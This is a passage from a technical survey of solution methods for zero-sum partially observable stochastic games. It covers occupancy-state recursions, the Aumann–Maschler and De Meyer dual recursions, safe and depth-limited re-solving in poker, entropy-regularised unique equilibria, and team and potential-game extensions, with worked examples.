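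The new coordinates describe an occupancy state as a set of weights on player 2's conditional states. In the ordinary coordinates, averaging $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives $b = 1/2$, where player 2 knows nothing and the value is 1/2. In the new coordinates, the average is a state where player 2 knows which case holds, and the value is 1/4. Each strategy of player 1 has a payoff linear in the weights. The value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex over all occupancy states.

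*ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2024) uses this shape to shrink the linear program that chooses a rule. If the program protects player 1 against each pure rule of player 2 separately, it needs one constraint per rule. With two actions and two observations, player 2 has 64 histories at stage 4 and therefore $2^{64}$, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, pure rules. Delage and colleagues had reduced the number of constraints by considering only the rules on their list. The newer program needs one constraint for each combination of a history, an action, an observation and a stored linear function, because player 2 can minimise separately at each history. With ten stored tents of twenty functions each, that is about 51,000 constraints.

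The 2024 algorithm updates the values at a sample of occupancy states, backwards from the last stage. Its error is proportional to the distance from the sample to the farthest occupancy state. It stores only lower bounds, the values that player 1 can guarantee, so it can't use HSVI's optimistic search.

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, then split every step of the recursion in two. The planner first fixes player 1's rule, which leads to an intermediate occupancy state that also records player 1's action:

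$$\sigma''(s, h_1, h_2, a_1) = \sigma(s, h_1, h_2)\, \gamma_1(a_1 \mid h_1).$$

The planner chooses player 2's rule from there. The players still act simultaneously in the game, although the planner calculates their rules in sequence. Each half-step needs its own smaller linear program, and the program can store and reuse the results of player 2's minimisation.

### A state for each player

Neither player can observe $\sigma$, so a plan that maps occupancy states to rules is a plan for the planner. In their 2025 paper, Escudie and colleagues argue that this breaks the match between the equilibria of the planner's game and those of the original. They give each player a separate state, the occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own past rules, whatever the opponent did. When player 1 uses the rule $\gamma_1$, the set $\Sigma_1$ becomes

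$$\{\tau(\sigma, \gamma_1, \gamma_2) : \sigma \in \Sigma_1,\ \gamma_2 \text{ any rule of player 2}\}.$$

Each set changes only with its owner's rules, and the two sets share only the actual occupancy state. At the end, each player's payoff is the worst total reward in their set.

After Alice's move, her set has one element, because Bob has not chosen anything yet. Bob's set has an element for every $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1, and he must choose $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ to guard against all of them. The total he minimises, $L(\beta_+, \beta_-)$, includes Alice's bonus and has its minimum at the equilibrium values 1/6 and 1/2.

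A set of distributions is awkward to store, and Escudie and colleagues write in their later paper on conservative policy iteration that no tractable representation of its value is known. They use Cunha and colleagues' coordinates instead. The conditional state $c_{h_2}$ depends on player 1's past rules but not on player 2's, because player 2's action probabilities cancel when we condition on $h_2$. Player 1's planning state is a focal belief, which is Escudie and colleagues' term for a distribution over these conditional states. Alice's focal belief gives weight $(p+q)/2$ to Bob's belief $b_+$ and the rest to $b_-$.

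The algorithm keeps one strategy for each player. In each iteration, it follows the occupancy states that the two current strategies produce. At each state, a linear program finds a better rule for each player, assuming that the player's later rules stay fixed and the opponent replies optimally. The algorithm averages the new rule into the old one with a small weight and mixes in a little random play so that no history drops out of the calculation. The averages converge to the set of Nash equilibria if the weights shrink at a suitable rate and the errors meet standard conditions. The algorithm never builds the optimal value function, because it needs only the value of the current strategies along the current path.

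### Which convexity holds

These papers appear to contradict one another. Buffet and colleagues report the 2016 result the wrong way round, as convex for the maximising player and concave for the minimising one. They also say that the value may not be convex or concave in any relevant statistic. In a later paper, Delage and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the earlier one, restate the result correctly and build on it. Bob's last stage confirms the original direction, since $W$ is concave in the distribution of what Alice, the maximiser, knows.

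A smaller source of confusion is that the 2026 paper on conservative policy iteration describes the value of a fixed strategy as concave on focal beliefs, although its formula is for single conditional states. The same paper proves that this value is linear on focal beliefs.

Most of the disagreement disappears once we specify the function and the coordinates. The table is written from the perspective of player 1, who maximises. For player 2, convex and concave are swapped.

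| Function | Coordinates | Shape | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the game | Player 1's marginal, with player 1's beliefs about $h_2$ fixed | Concave | Wiggers and colleagues |
| Value of the game | Player 2's marginal, with player 2's beliefs about $h_1$ fixed | Convex | Wiggers and colleagues |
| Value of the game | Entries of the occupancy state | Lipschitz, and a maximum of concave functions | Buffet and colleagues; Cunha and colleagues |
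| Value of the game | Weights on player 2's conditional states | Convex | Cunha and colleagues |
| What a fixed strategy of player 1 guarantees | Weights on player 2's conditional states | Linear | Escudie and colleagues (2026) |
| What a fixed strategy of player 1 guarantees | One conditional state | Concave | Escudie and colleagues (2026) |

The remark by Buffet and colleagues therefore holds for the ordinary coordinates, as the example with the safe payoff shows, but not for every choice of coordinates.

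### When the occupancy state is small

In some games most of the occupancy state is redundant. If both players see the state, the occupancy state reduces to that state, and the recursion is Shapley's. If all actions and observations are public, it reduces to an ordinary belief, since neither player has private information.

In a one-sided game, player 1 sees the state and also everything that player 2 sees and does. Buffet and colleagues describe work by Karel Horák, Branislav Bošanský and Michal Pěchouček on such games. Player 2's history is then common information, and nothing in player 1's past apart from the current state affects future payoffs. The recursion needs only player 2's belief $b$. If player 1's rule gives action $a_1$ probability $\gamma_1(a_1 \mid s)$ in state $s$, and player 2 then takes action $a_2$ and observes $o_2$, the belief becomes

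$$b'(s') \propto \sum_s b(s) \sum_{a_1} \gamma_1(a_1 \mid s)\, P(s', o_2 \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

The new belief still depends on player 1's rule. This dependence ruled out the recursion of Nayyar and colleagues, but it causes no problem when computing the value of a zero-sum game. The belief has one entry per state, however many stages have passed. Alice and Bob's game is one-sided because Alice knows $X_2$ and everything Bob has seen, and $W(b)$ is the value function of its last stage. Although the number of entries stays fixed, Hammar and Alpcan point out in *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* that these beliefs form a continuous space that often has many dimensions.

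Horák and Bošanský also studied games with public observations. Each player sees their own private state exactly, and both players receive the same public signals about both states. Each player's belief about the other's private state is then common knowledge, and this pair of beliefs replaces the occupancy state. As in the one-sided games, Horák and Bošanský use the convexity or concavity of the value to maintain upper and lower bounds in a version of HSVI.

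Poker falls between these cases and the general one. The bets are public but the hands are not, so the planner can split the occupancy state into a separate common-information belief for each public history. The transitions become random again, because chance and the players' actions determine which public history occurs. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as a game of perfect information whose states are these beliefs and whose actions are decision rules.

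### As large as the set of histories

Without such structure, the occupancy state is as large as the set of joint histories. With two actions and two observations per player, there are 65,536 joint histories at stage 5 and about 69 billion at stage 10. In sequence form, one linear program solves an entire five-stage game with at most 279,620 payoff coefficients. The recursion may therefore not look like an improvement over solving the whole tree, since its last state is almost as large as the tree.

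The researchers who build these solvers also raise this objection. The 2026 paper on conservative policy iteration states that the number of entries grows exponentially with the horizon. Delage and colleagues add that their search has infinitely many possible futures at each step, and concede that breaking the game into stages often does not reduce the total computing time.

Part of their reply is that a solver seldom needs the full list. It can ignore histories that have probability zero under the current rules and merge histories that lead to the same beliefs about the state and the opponent's history. In the two-player tiger problem, if both players have listened twice, the planner can merge hearing left then right with hearing right then left. Delage and colleagues use this kind of merging, which loses nothing and helps most when each player's part of the game evolves independently.

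Solving one occupancy state also gives information about others, through the Lipschitz bounds and the stored tents, whereas the sequence form treats every part of the tree separately. A solver can then concentrate on the occupancy states that good play might produce. The worst case does not change, because the 2024 error bound is small only if the sample comes close to every occupancy state, and the number of points this takes grows rapidly with the number of entries.

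## From the value of the game to a strategy that can be played

The planner's recursion gives the value of every finite-horizon zero-sum POSG, but in Alice and Bob's game the value does not determine Bob's strategy. Game theorists encountered this problem in the 1960s, in games much simpler than POSGs, and poker researchers encountered it again when they tried to solve large games one part at a time.

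### One informed player

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated games in which only one player knows the payoffs. Chance draws a state $k$ from a known distribution $b$ and shows it to player 1. The state then stays fixed while the two players play a zero-sum game for a fixed number of stages, with payoffs $A_k(i, j)$ when player 1 chooses $i$ and player 2 chooses $j$. Both players see all the actions, but player 2 sees no payoffs until the end.

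Suppose player 1 chooses action $i$ in state $k$ with probability $x_k(i)$. An observer who knows these probabilities sees $i$ with probability $\bar x(i) = \sum_k b_k x_k(i)$ and then updates the belief to $b^i_k = b_k x_k(i) / \bar x(i)$. With $V_0 = 0$, the value satisfies

$$V_{t+1}(b) = \max_x \min_y \Big\{ \sum_{k,i,j} b_k\, x_k(i)\, A_k(i,j)\, y(j) + \sum_i \bar x(i)\, V_t(b^i) \Big\}.$$

The formula also gives player 1 an optimal strategy. Player 1 plays the maximising $x$, updates $b$ using $x$, and repeats this with one stage fewer. Player 2's actions do not enter the update, so player 1 always has the correct belief and secures $V_t(b)$ against any opponent.

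In a game with two equally likely states, player 1 earns 1 for top against left in state 1 and for bottom against right in state 2, and 0 otherwise. With one stage left, player 1 chooses top in state 1 and bottom in state 2, and earns $\min(b, 1-b)$, where $b$ is the probability of state 1. With two stages left and $b = 1/2$, player 1 does best to choose between top and bottom with a fair coin in the first stage, whatever the state. This earns 1/4 and keeps the belief at 1/2, so player 1 earns 1/2 in the last stage, for a total of 3/4. Using the information in the first stage would earn 1/2 there and nothing in the last stage.

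Player 2 cannot use this procedure. The belief is 1/2 after either action, and at 1/2 player 2 has the same expected loss from every reply in the last stage. But if player 2 tosses a coin in both stages, player 1 can choose top twice in state 1 and bottom twice in state 2, and get 1 on average. To hold player 1 to 3/4, player 2 must toss a coin in the first stage and then choose left with a probability exactly 1/2 higher after bottom than after top, for example 3/4 after bottom and 1/4 after top. As in Alice and Bob's game, the uninformed player must reply differently to the two actions even though the belief is the same after both.

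The gap does not close as the game gets longer. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value per stage approaches the smallest concave function that lies at or above $u$, where $u(b)$ is the value of one stage if player 1 ignores the information. Here $u(b) = b(1-b)$ is already concave, so the value per stage falls from 1/2 with one stage to 3/8 with two, and approaches 1/4 as the number of stages grows. That limit gives even less information about how player 2 should respond to player 1's past actions.

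### The uninformed player's own recursion

Bernard De Meyer supplied the missing strategy in 1996 with a dual game. In it, player 1 secretly chooses the state and pays a price $z_k$ for it, and the rest of the game proceeds as before. Its value $W_t(z)$ and the original value determine each other:

$$W_t(z) = \max_b \Big\{ V_t(b) - \sum_k b_k z_k \Big\}, \qquad V_t(b) = \min_z \Big\{ W_t(z) + \sum_k b_k z_k \Big\}.$$

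An optimal strategy for player 2 in the dual game holds player 1 to at most $W_t(z) + z_k$ in each state $k$. If $z$ attains the minimum in the second formula, the average of these bounds over $b$ is $V_t(b)$, so the same strategy is optimal in the original game.

The dual game has its own recursion. If player 2 uses the probabilities $y$ and player 1 chooses $i$, player 1 earns an expected $\sum_j A_k(i,j)\, y(j)$ in state $k$. Call the vector of these amounts $A_i y$. Subtracting it from the prices gives

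$$W_{t+1}(z) = \min_y \max_i W_t(z - A_i y), \qquad W_0(z) = \max_k (-z_k).$$

Player 2 can follow this recursion during play without knowing player 1's strategy, because the new prices depend only on player 2's own probabilities and on an action that both players see.

In the example the right prices are 3/4 for each state, and $W_2$ is then 0. Player 2 tosses a coin first. If player 1 chooses top, the expected payoff so far is 1/2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The remaining prices, which are the amounts player 1 may still earn in each state, are therefore 1/4 and 3/4. Player 2 meets them exactly by choosing left with probability 1/4. If player 1 chooses bottom, the remaining prices are 3/4 and 1/4, and player 2 chooses left with probability 3/4.

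### Re-solving part of a game

Poker programs need something similar because they often compute a rough strategy for the whole game and refine it during play. The obvious way to refine it, called unsafe re-solving, is to take the belief that the rough strategy produces at the current point, treat it as a chance move, and solve the rest of the game.

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) gives a small example. Player 2 secretly chooses a standard or an altered guessing game, player 1 chooses heads or tails, and player 2 guesses which. In the standard game, player 2 earns 2 for correctly guessing heads, 1 for correctly guessing tails and 0 for a wrong guess. In the altered game, player 2 earns 1 for correctly guessing heads, −1 for correctly guessing tails and 2 for a wrong guess. If player 1 chooses heads with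 probability $h$, player 2 can earn $\max(2h, 1-h)$ in the standard game and $\max(2-h, 3h-1)$ in the altered one. The only equilibrium has $h = 2/3$, where each game is worth 4/3 to player 2, who chooses the altered game with probability 2/3.

If we fix that probability and solve for player 1's move again, player 2 earns an average of 4/3 for every $h$ from 1/3 to 3/4, so this calculation doesn't determine which $h$ player 1 should use. But if player 1 uses $h = 1/3$, an opponent who always chooses the altered game earns 5/3.

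*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, by Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling, removes the danger by recording the most the opponent could expect against the old strategy from each of their private histories at the start of the part being solved. The new strategy must not let the opponent expect more from any of these histories. In the guessing game both recorded values are 4/3, so $2h \le 4/3$ and $2 - h \le 4/3$, and only $h = 2/3$ satisfies both.

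The same constraints determine Bob's replies. In equilibrium Alice can earn at most 1/2 when $X_1 = +1$ and 1 when $X_1 = -1$. If she picks $+1$, her bonus of 1/6 reduces these amounts to 1/3 and 5/6, so Bob needs $2\beta_+ \le 1/3$ and $1 - \beta_+ \le 5/6$, which together give $\beta_+ = 1/6$. If she picks $-1$, the full amounts remain and the constraints give $\beta_- = 1/2$.

In larger games a solver can enforce the constraints by adding a choice at the start of the part being solved:

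1. Chance draws a starting situation, with probabilities that include chance's moves and the re-solving player's own past strategy but leave out the opponent's.
2. The opponent sees their private history and either stops, for a payoff equal to the recorded number, or plays on.
3. If the opponent plays on, the game continues under its original rules.

The opponent's past probabilities are left out because the opponent may have deviated from them. The opponent can always get the recorded amount by stopping. The re-solving player can hold them to that amount by playing the old strategy, so an optimal strategy in the enlarged game does too. Burch and colleagues prove that replacing the old strategy with this one does not raise the player's exploitability in the whole game. If the recorded numbers and the new solution are only approximate, exploitability rises by an amount proportional to their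 errors.

Their test used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, kept only the first round and the recorded numbers, and solved the second round again. With the constraints, exploitability fell towards zero as the solver ran longer, but without them it levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. The constraints slowed the solver by about a tenth of a percent.

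The two methods also differ when the first strategy is poor. Burch and colleagues started from a strategy that treated some different hands as identical and was exploitable by 0.382 chips per hand. Safe re-solving lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe re-solving left it at 0.39. Against the original strategy, the unsafe method won about 0.004 more chips per hand. It is therefore a reasonable choice only for a player who has reliable information about how the opponent played earlier.

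### From one re-solving step to a whole match

A program can repeat this step throughout a match, which *Student of Games* (2021) calls continual re-solving. It solves the first few moves, plays, and solves again from the new situation at each later decision. Between decisions it needs only the opponent's recorded values and the probability that its own strategy would have reached each of its private histories. DeepStack, described in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, worked this way and was the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em.

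Continual re-solving is easy to apply in poker because the players see all the bets and know whose turn it is. In blind chess, by contrast, a player may learn that a piece was captured without learning which enemy piece took it. In other games, a player may not know how many moves the opponent has made. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019) extends the method to general two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

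Researchers first had to define where a part of the game begins. Two histories belong together if at least one player cannot tell them apart, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Player 1 may be able to distinguish $g$ from $h$, but if player 1 confuses $g$ with $g'$ and player 2 confuses $g'$ with $h$, then it is not common knowledge that $g$ and $h$ are different. All histories connected this way form a common-knowledge public state. In poker, such a state consists of every possible pair of hands after a given sequence of bets. These states are the smallest groups of histories from which a solver can start without splitting any player's information set.

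### Letting the opponent choose at the depth limit

Re-solving to the end of the game may still take too long. Chess programs look a few moves ahead and then use an estimate of each position's value. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the rock-paper-scissors game in which scissors doubles the payoffs to show why this fails when information is imperfect. If player 1 stops the search before player 2's move and uses equilibrium values there, all three of player 1's actions are worth 0. Any strategy then looks optimal, although only one is an equilibrium strategy. These values are calculated as if player 2 would keep playing the equilibrium strategy even if player 1 always played rock.

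Their alternative lets the opponent choose, at the depth limit, among several strategies for the rest of the game. The payoff is what player 1 would then earn on average by following a fixed strategy. The opponent must make the same choice at all histories they cannot tell apart. In the example, the opponent chooses among always rock, always paper and always scissors, which restores the original game.

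Suppose player 1's fixed strategy comes from an equilibrium that player 1 has followed so far, and the opponent may choose any pure strategy. Brown and colleagues prove that the values of those pure strategies, together with the opponent's recorded values at the start, are enough to compute player 1's equilibrium strategy in the part being solved.

In practice, nobody has such an equilibrium or can list all the opponent's strategies, so Brown and colleagues used a rough precomputed strategy for player 1, called a blueprint, and a few strategies for the opponent. The opponent's strategies can come from distorting the blueprint, for example by making the opponent fold ten times as often, or from repeatedly solving the limited game and adding a best response to the solution. The opponent chooses separately at every private history, so ten strategies and 100 histories allow $10^{100}$ combinations.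 Brown and colleagues used four strategies on the second betting round and ten on the first. Their program defeated two earlier leading programs at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

The theorem does not explain this success, because it assumes an equilibrium strategy for the part of the game that the search was meant to avoid solving. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, say that the rough blueprint and the short list of opponent strategies could together produce a highly exploitable result. They conjecture that in practice the errors from the two are more likely to offset each other. The win over earlier programs is good evidence about poker, but it does not bound how much a best-responding opponent could gain.

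### Which values are enough

Kovařík and colleagues also asked what a value function must provide, in general, for a search that stops at a depth limit. They call the part of the game before the limit the trunk. A value function takes both players' strategies in the trunk and returns a number for each history at the limit.

The value of the occupancy state is the simplest candidate. If a program assigns this number to every history at the limit, the equilibria of the shortened game are exactly the beginnings of equilibria in the full game. But because the number is the same for every history, it doesn't show which actions led to good results, so it doesn't help an algorithm that improves a strategy one history at a time find those equilibria.

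The next candidate gives each history its own value and requires both players to continue optimally wherever the trunk strategy leads. Kovařík and colleagues call such a function reachably optimal. It still fails with counterfactual regret minimisation, as a longer version of the matching game shows. Player 1 wins 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise, except that two heads are worth slightly more. Player 1 then either does nothing or gives player 2 a thousand points. Giving the points away is never in player 1's interest, but the values of a reachably optimal function may be based on player 1 doing so after any first action that player 1 currently never takes.

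Regret minimisation starts with each player choosing heads or tails with equal probability. The small extra payoff for two heads moves player 1 to heads and player 2 to tails. Player 1 now loses 1 every time and should switch to tails, but the value function assigns a loss of 999 to that switch. Neither player changes again, and the algorithm settles on a strategy far from equilibrium.

A counterfactually optimal function rules this out by requiring each player to continue optimally at every history that player could reach by deviating alone. A program can compute it by fixing the trunk, solving the rest of the game, and then replacing each player's choices with best responses at histories that only that player's deviation would reach. Kovařík and colleagues prove that regret minimisation with these values produces trunk strategies whose exploitability tends to zero. A universally optimal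 function also requires optimal play at histories that occur only if both players deviate. One way to get it is to add a little random play to the trunk and take the limit as the randomness vanishes, much as in a trembling-hand equilibrium.

| Value function | Where continuation must be optimal | What it needs to know | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachably optimal | Histories that the trunk strategy reaches | Probability of each joint history | The value of the game, and methods that compare whole strategies |
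| Counterfactually optimal | Also histories that one player could reach by deviating | Each player's own probability of reaching each private history | Regret minimisation and best responses |
| Universally optimal | All histories at the limit | Beliefs at every private history, including unreached ones | Also ordinary minimax search when players see everything |

The opponent's choice among continuation strategies fits the same scheme. It amounts to a value function that is optimal only against a restricted set of strategies.

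Each of these functions can work on one public state at a time, since values there do not depend on the probabilities of histories in other public states. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, a smaller set of histories is not enough. For any trunk and any two histories in the same common-knowledge public state, the game can be continued so that lowering the probability of one history to zero changes the equilibrium value of the other. Both versions of the game have a unique equilibrium, so the change does not come from selecting among several equilibria. Particular games may allow a smaller summary, but a method for all games has to keep the probabilities for the whole public state.

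Correct values need not be unique. In the ordinary matching game, suppose player 1 has tossed a coin and the limit comes before player 2's choice. If player 2 also tosses a coin, heads and tails are both worth 0 to player 1. If player 2 always chooses heads, they are worth 1 and −1. Both continuations are universally optimal. This could cause problems for a neural network that learns values from examples, because it might average targets from different solutions. For reachably optimal functions, such an average is again optimal, but whether this holds for the two stronger kinds is an open question. The non-uniqueness caused no trouble in Kovařík and colleagues' experiments, where a simple network trained on random situations worked about as well as solving the later parts exactly.

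### Strategies from the occupancy-state solvers

The solvers that recurse on occupancy states face the same difficulty, because joining the decision rules from each stage can produce an exploitable strategy. Delage and colleagues avoid this by storing every bound with a strategy that achieves it. With each of player 2's strategies, they store a limit for each of player 1's private histories. These limits serve the same purpose as De Meyer's prices and the recorded values in poker.

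The dual of the linear program that chooses player 1's rule assigns a probability to each of player 2's stored strategies. In Alice's stage, the final list had three strategies for Bob: always up, always down, and down after $+1$ but up after $-1$. The dual gives them probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Bob chooses up with probability 1/6 after $+1$ and with probability $\frac16 + \frac13 = \frac12$ after $-1$, which is his equilibrium strategy.

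In longer games, each stored strategy consists of a rule for one stage and a distribution over the strategies stored for the next. Player 2 draws a stored strategy, uses its rule, draws the next strategy from its distribution, and repeats until the game ends. Delage and colleagues also convert this procedure into ordinary action probabilities at each private history. They prove that once the upper and lower bounds at the start of the game differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the strategies attached to the best bounds form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The search therefore produces the strategies along with the value, but a player cannot reconstruct them from the values alone.

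### Making the equilibrium unique

Sokota and colleagues change what counts as a solution. Re-solving with opponent values works, but they point out that a small change in those values can abruptly change the resulting strategy, and that a program has to estimate the values separately from its ordinary training. The poker program ReBeL instead relies on the averaging in regret minimisation, so the player must follow the computed strategy to the end of the part it searched before searching again.

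Their proposal adds a small reward for randomness. The entropy of a player's action probabilities $\delta$ is $H(\delta) = -\sum_a \delta(a) \log \delta(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. At every decision the acting player gains $\alpha H(\delta)$ and the opponent loses the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. For any $\alpha > 0$, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and so does every later part of it, starting from any belief.

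The recursion on beliefs is safe because the equilibrium is unique. The first decision rule in the announced game always belongs to some equilibrium of the original game, and now there is only one, so the rule leads to the correct belief for the next stage. The game from that belief also has only one equilibrium, which must be the rest of the whole-game equilibrium. The same argument applies at each later stage. Sokota and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium rules change continuously with the belief.

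In Alice and Bob's game, Bob's last-stage loss $\min(2b, 1-b)$ becomes $-\alpha \log\big(e^{-2b/\alpha} + e^{-(1-b)/\alpha}\big)$, a smoothed version of the same function, and his best reply is to choose up with probability

$$\beta(b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(3b-1)/\alpha}}.$$

This is a single function of his belief, which he uses after either pick. Solving the equilibrium conditions numerically, with Alice's bonus at 1/6, gives:

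| $\alpha$ | Alice picks $+1$ when $X_1 = +1$, $-1$ | Bob's belief after $+1$, $-1$ | Bob chooses up after $+1$, $-1$ | Bob's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.167, 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.344, 0.672 | 0.339, 0.333 | 0.162, 0.500 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.458, 0.724 | 0.388, 0.338 | 0.163, 0.466 | 0.019 |

The entropy term shifts Alice's probabilities just enough to separate Bob's two beliefs, so one function can give him a different reply for each. It also introduces a small bias. Sokota and colleagues prove that exploitability is at most $\alpha T \log m$ when a player has $m$ actions at each of $T$ decisions. Here the bound is 0.014 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.139 for $\alpha = 0.1$.

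A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bias but makes the strategy more sensitive to errors in beliefs. If Bob's belief is 1/3 and he overestimates it by 0.005, his probability of choosing up falls by about 0.32 when $\alpha = 0.01$ and by about 0.04 when $\alpha = 0.1$. A program that approximates beliefs therefore cannot make $\alpha$ arbitrarily small. One compromise is to start with a large $\alpha$ and lower it slowly.

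Sokota and colleagues tried this on the modified rock-paper-scissors game and on three-card Kuhn poker. In rock-paper-scissors, the solver without regularisation solved the announced game, but its strategy for the second player remained highly exploitable in the original. A fixed $\alpha$ lowered the exploitability, but not to zero, and a gradually decreasing $\alpha$ brought it to zero. Both games are small enough to solve by hand, so the results confirm the theorem but do not show whether the method beats re-solving in a large game. The 2023 paper leaves that comparison to later work.

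Regularisation has had a harder test in training that uses no recursion on beliefs. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) describes and builds on regularised Nash dynamics, a learning method that penalises a neural network's strategy for moving away from a reference strategy. Once learning settles at the unique equilibrium of the penalised game, that equilibrium becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. The bias from the penalty shrinks with each round, and the method reached human-level play at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of all their pieces. This supports the idea that a unique equilibrium makes learning stable. However, the trained network acts on its own observations and never computes a shared belief, so the result does not test the theorem on belief-based play.

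The learned strategies can also contain errors. Kubíček and colleagues trained the method for three days on a small version of Battleships. In a position where only five squares were worth shooting at, the network chose them less than 45% of the time. They then added safe search during play. A second network, trained on the same games, estimates the values of several altered opponent strategies. Search uses these values both as the choices at its depth limit and as the opponent's recorded values at its start. It improved results against the original network in Battleships and in the card game Goofspiel. In Leduc hold'em and a small version of Goofspiel, where exploitability can be measured exactly, search lowered it or left it unchanged.

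## Shared and partly conflicting interests

The methods for recovering a strategy all rely on a zero-sum game having a single value. A team, whose players have identical rewards, does not need these methods, because its players can recurse on beliefs that depend on their own strategies and still obtain strategies they can play. In games between these two extremes, a late stage can have several equilibrium values, and the players' earlier actions depend on which one they expect.

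### Why the recursion works for teams

When beliefs depend on strategies, a virtual player who sees only the common information cannot update the common-information belief $B$, because the update contains the other virtual player's decision rule. Nayyar and colleagues solve this problem for teams by adding the missing information and later removing it:

1. Replace the players with virtual players.
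2. Let each virtual player also see every rule the other has chosen so far, so that both can compute $B$. This cannot lower the team's best payoff, because the virtual players are free to ignore the extra information.
3. Work backwards over beliefs, choosing both rules together:
$$V_{t+1}(B) = \max_{\gamma_1, \gamma_2} \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a) + V_t\big(F(B, \gamma_1, \gamma_2, z)\big)\big].$$
This gives a best pair of rules $\psi^*(B)$ for every belief.
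4. Remove the extra information. Each virtual player now calculates the other's last rule from $\psi^*$ and the last belief instead of observing it.

If both players follow the plan, the rules they calculate are the rules they use, so the beliefs, actions and expected payoff are the same as in step 3. Even without the extra information, the team therefore gets the best payoff possible with it. The plan is also a Nash equilibrium, since no joint strategy earns more.

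In the team version of Alice and Bob's game, step 3 gives Alice's move the value

$$\tfrac{p+q}{12} + \max\!\big(p, \tfrac q2\big) + \max\!\big(1-q, \tfrac{1-p}{2}\big),$$

which is the zero-sum formula with maxima in place of minima. Its largest value is 25/12, at $p = 1$, $q = 0$. The inferior equilibrium, worth 13/12, is a local maximum at $p = 0$, $q = 1$, and the recursion avoids it because it maximises over both rules together.

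The recursion is valid for every team, but the joint maximisation takes a lot of computation. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, look for teams in which it is manageable. The players also choose what to tell one another, with a penalty for communicating. Most of the results concern quasi-classical information, where a player whose observations depend on a teammate's action also knows what the teammate knew when acting. The paper converts such problems into ones where beliefs don't depend on strategies, and also solves some team problems where they do.

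### The step that fails for games

When the players have different payoffs, the virtual players can still go through steps 1 to 3, using an equilibrium at each belief instead of the joint maximum, but step 4 fails. Let $\sigma_i$ be player $i$'s strategy with the extra information, and let $\hat\sigma_i$ be the strategy in which player $i$ calculates the other player's rules instead. The two strategies are equivalent on the planned path, so $J_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = J_i(\hat\sigma_1, \hat\sigma_2)$ for both players.

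Suppose player 2 deviates to another strategy $\rho$. Player 1 sees the new rules and adjusts under $\sigma_1$, but keeps using the belief that the plan implies under $\hat\sigma_1$, so $J_2(\sigma_1, \rho)$ and $J_2(\hat\sigma_1, \rho)$ can differ. Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs after a deviation, so $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ can be an equilibrium when $(\hat\sigma_1, \hat\sigma_2)$ is not.

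In the zero-sum version of Alice and Bob's game, with Bob breaking ties in favour of up, Alice's payoff from deviating depends heavily on whether Bob sees the deviation. When she switches to always picking the same number as $X_1$, she gets 1/12 if Bob sees her new rule and 25/12 if he does not. A teammate could also deviate unseen, but would gain nothing by it.

The team method extends to some games in which the players have different rewards. A potential game has a function $\Phi$ of the joint strategy that, whenever one player alone deviates, changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Any joint strategy that maximises $\Phi$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium. For example, if each player earns a shared reward plus a private bonus that only the other players can influence, the team recursion finds an equilibrium of the game when applied to the shared reward alone.

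Teams are a special case of partially observable Markov potential games (*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, 2026). *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) applies the common-information approach to these games.

### One belief, several values

In most games there is no function like $\Phi$, and the players have to choose among equilibria with different payoffs. For example, suppose a game has two players and two stages. In the first stage, each player works or shirks. If both work, each gets 3, and if both shirk, each gets 1. If only one works, the worker gets 0 and the shirker gets 4. In the second stage, each goes north or south. Each gets 3 if both go north, 1 if both go south, and 0 otherwise. The players learn their payoffs only at the end, but between the stages they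 see a public signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if both worked and 0.2 otherwise.

The second stage has three equilibria: both players go north and get 3 each, both go south and get 1 each, or each goes north with probability 1/4 and gets 3/4 on average. The first stage does not affect anything that matters for the second, so the common-information belief is the same after either signal. The table compares ways of choosing between the first two equilibria. The middle columns give a player's total payoff from working and from shirking when the other player works.

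| After a good signal | After a bad signal | Working | Shirking | Total in a pure equilibrium of the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 6 | 7 | 4 (both shirk) |
| South | South | 4 | 5 | 2 (both shirk) |
| North | South | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 (both work) or 2.4 (both shirk) |
| South | North | 4.2 | 6.6 | 3.6 (both shirk) |

If the players always choose the best second-stage equilibrium, they both shirk in the first stage and get 4. They get 5.8 only if they go south after a bad signal, which is worse for both at that point. In a team, by contrast, choosing the best continuation at every belief is optimal.

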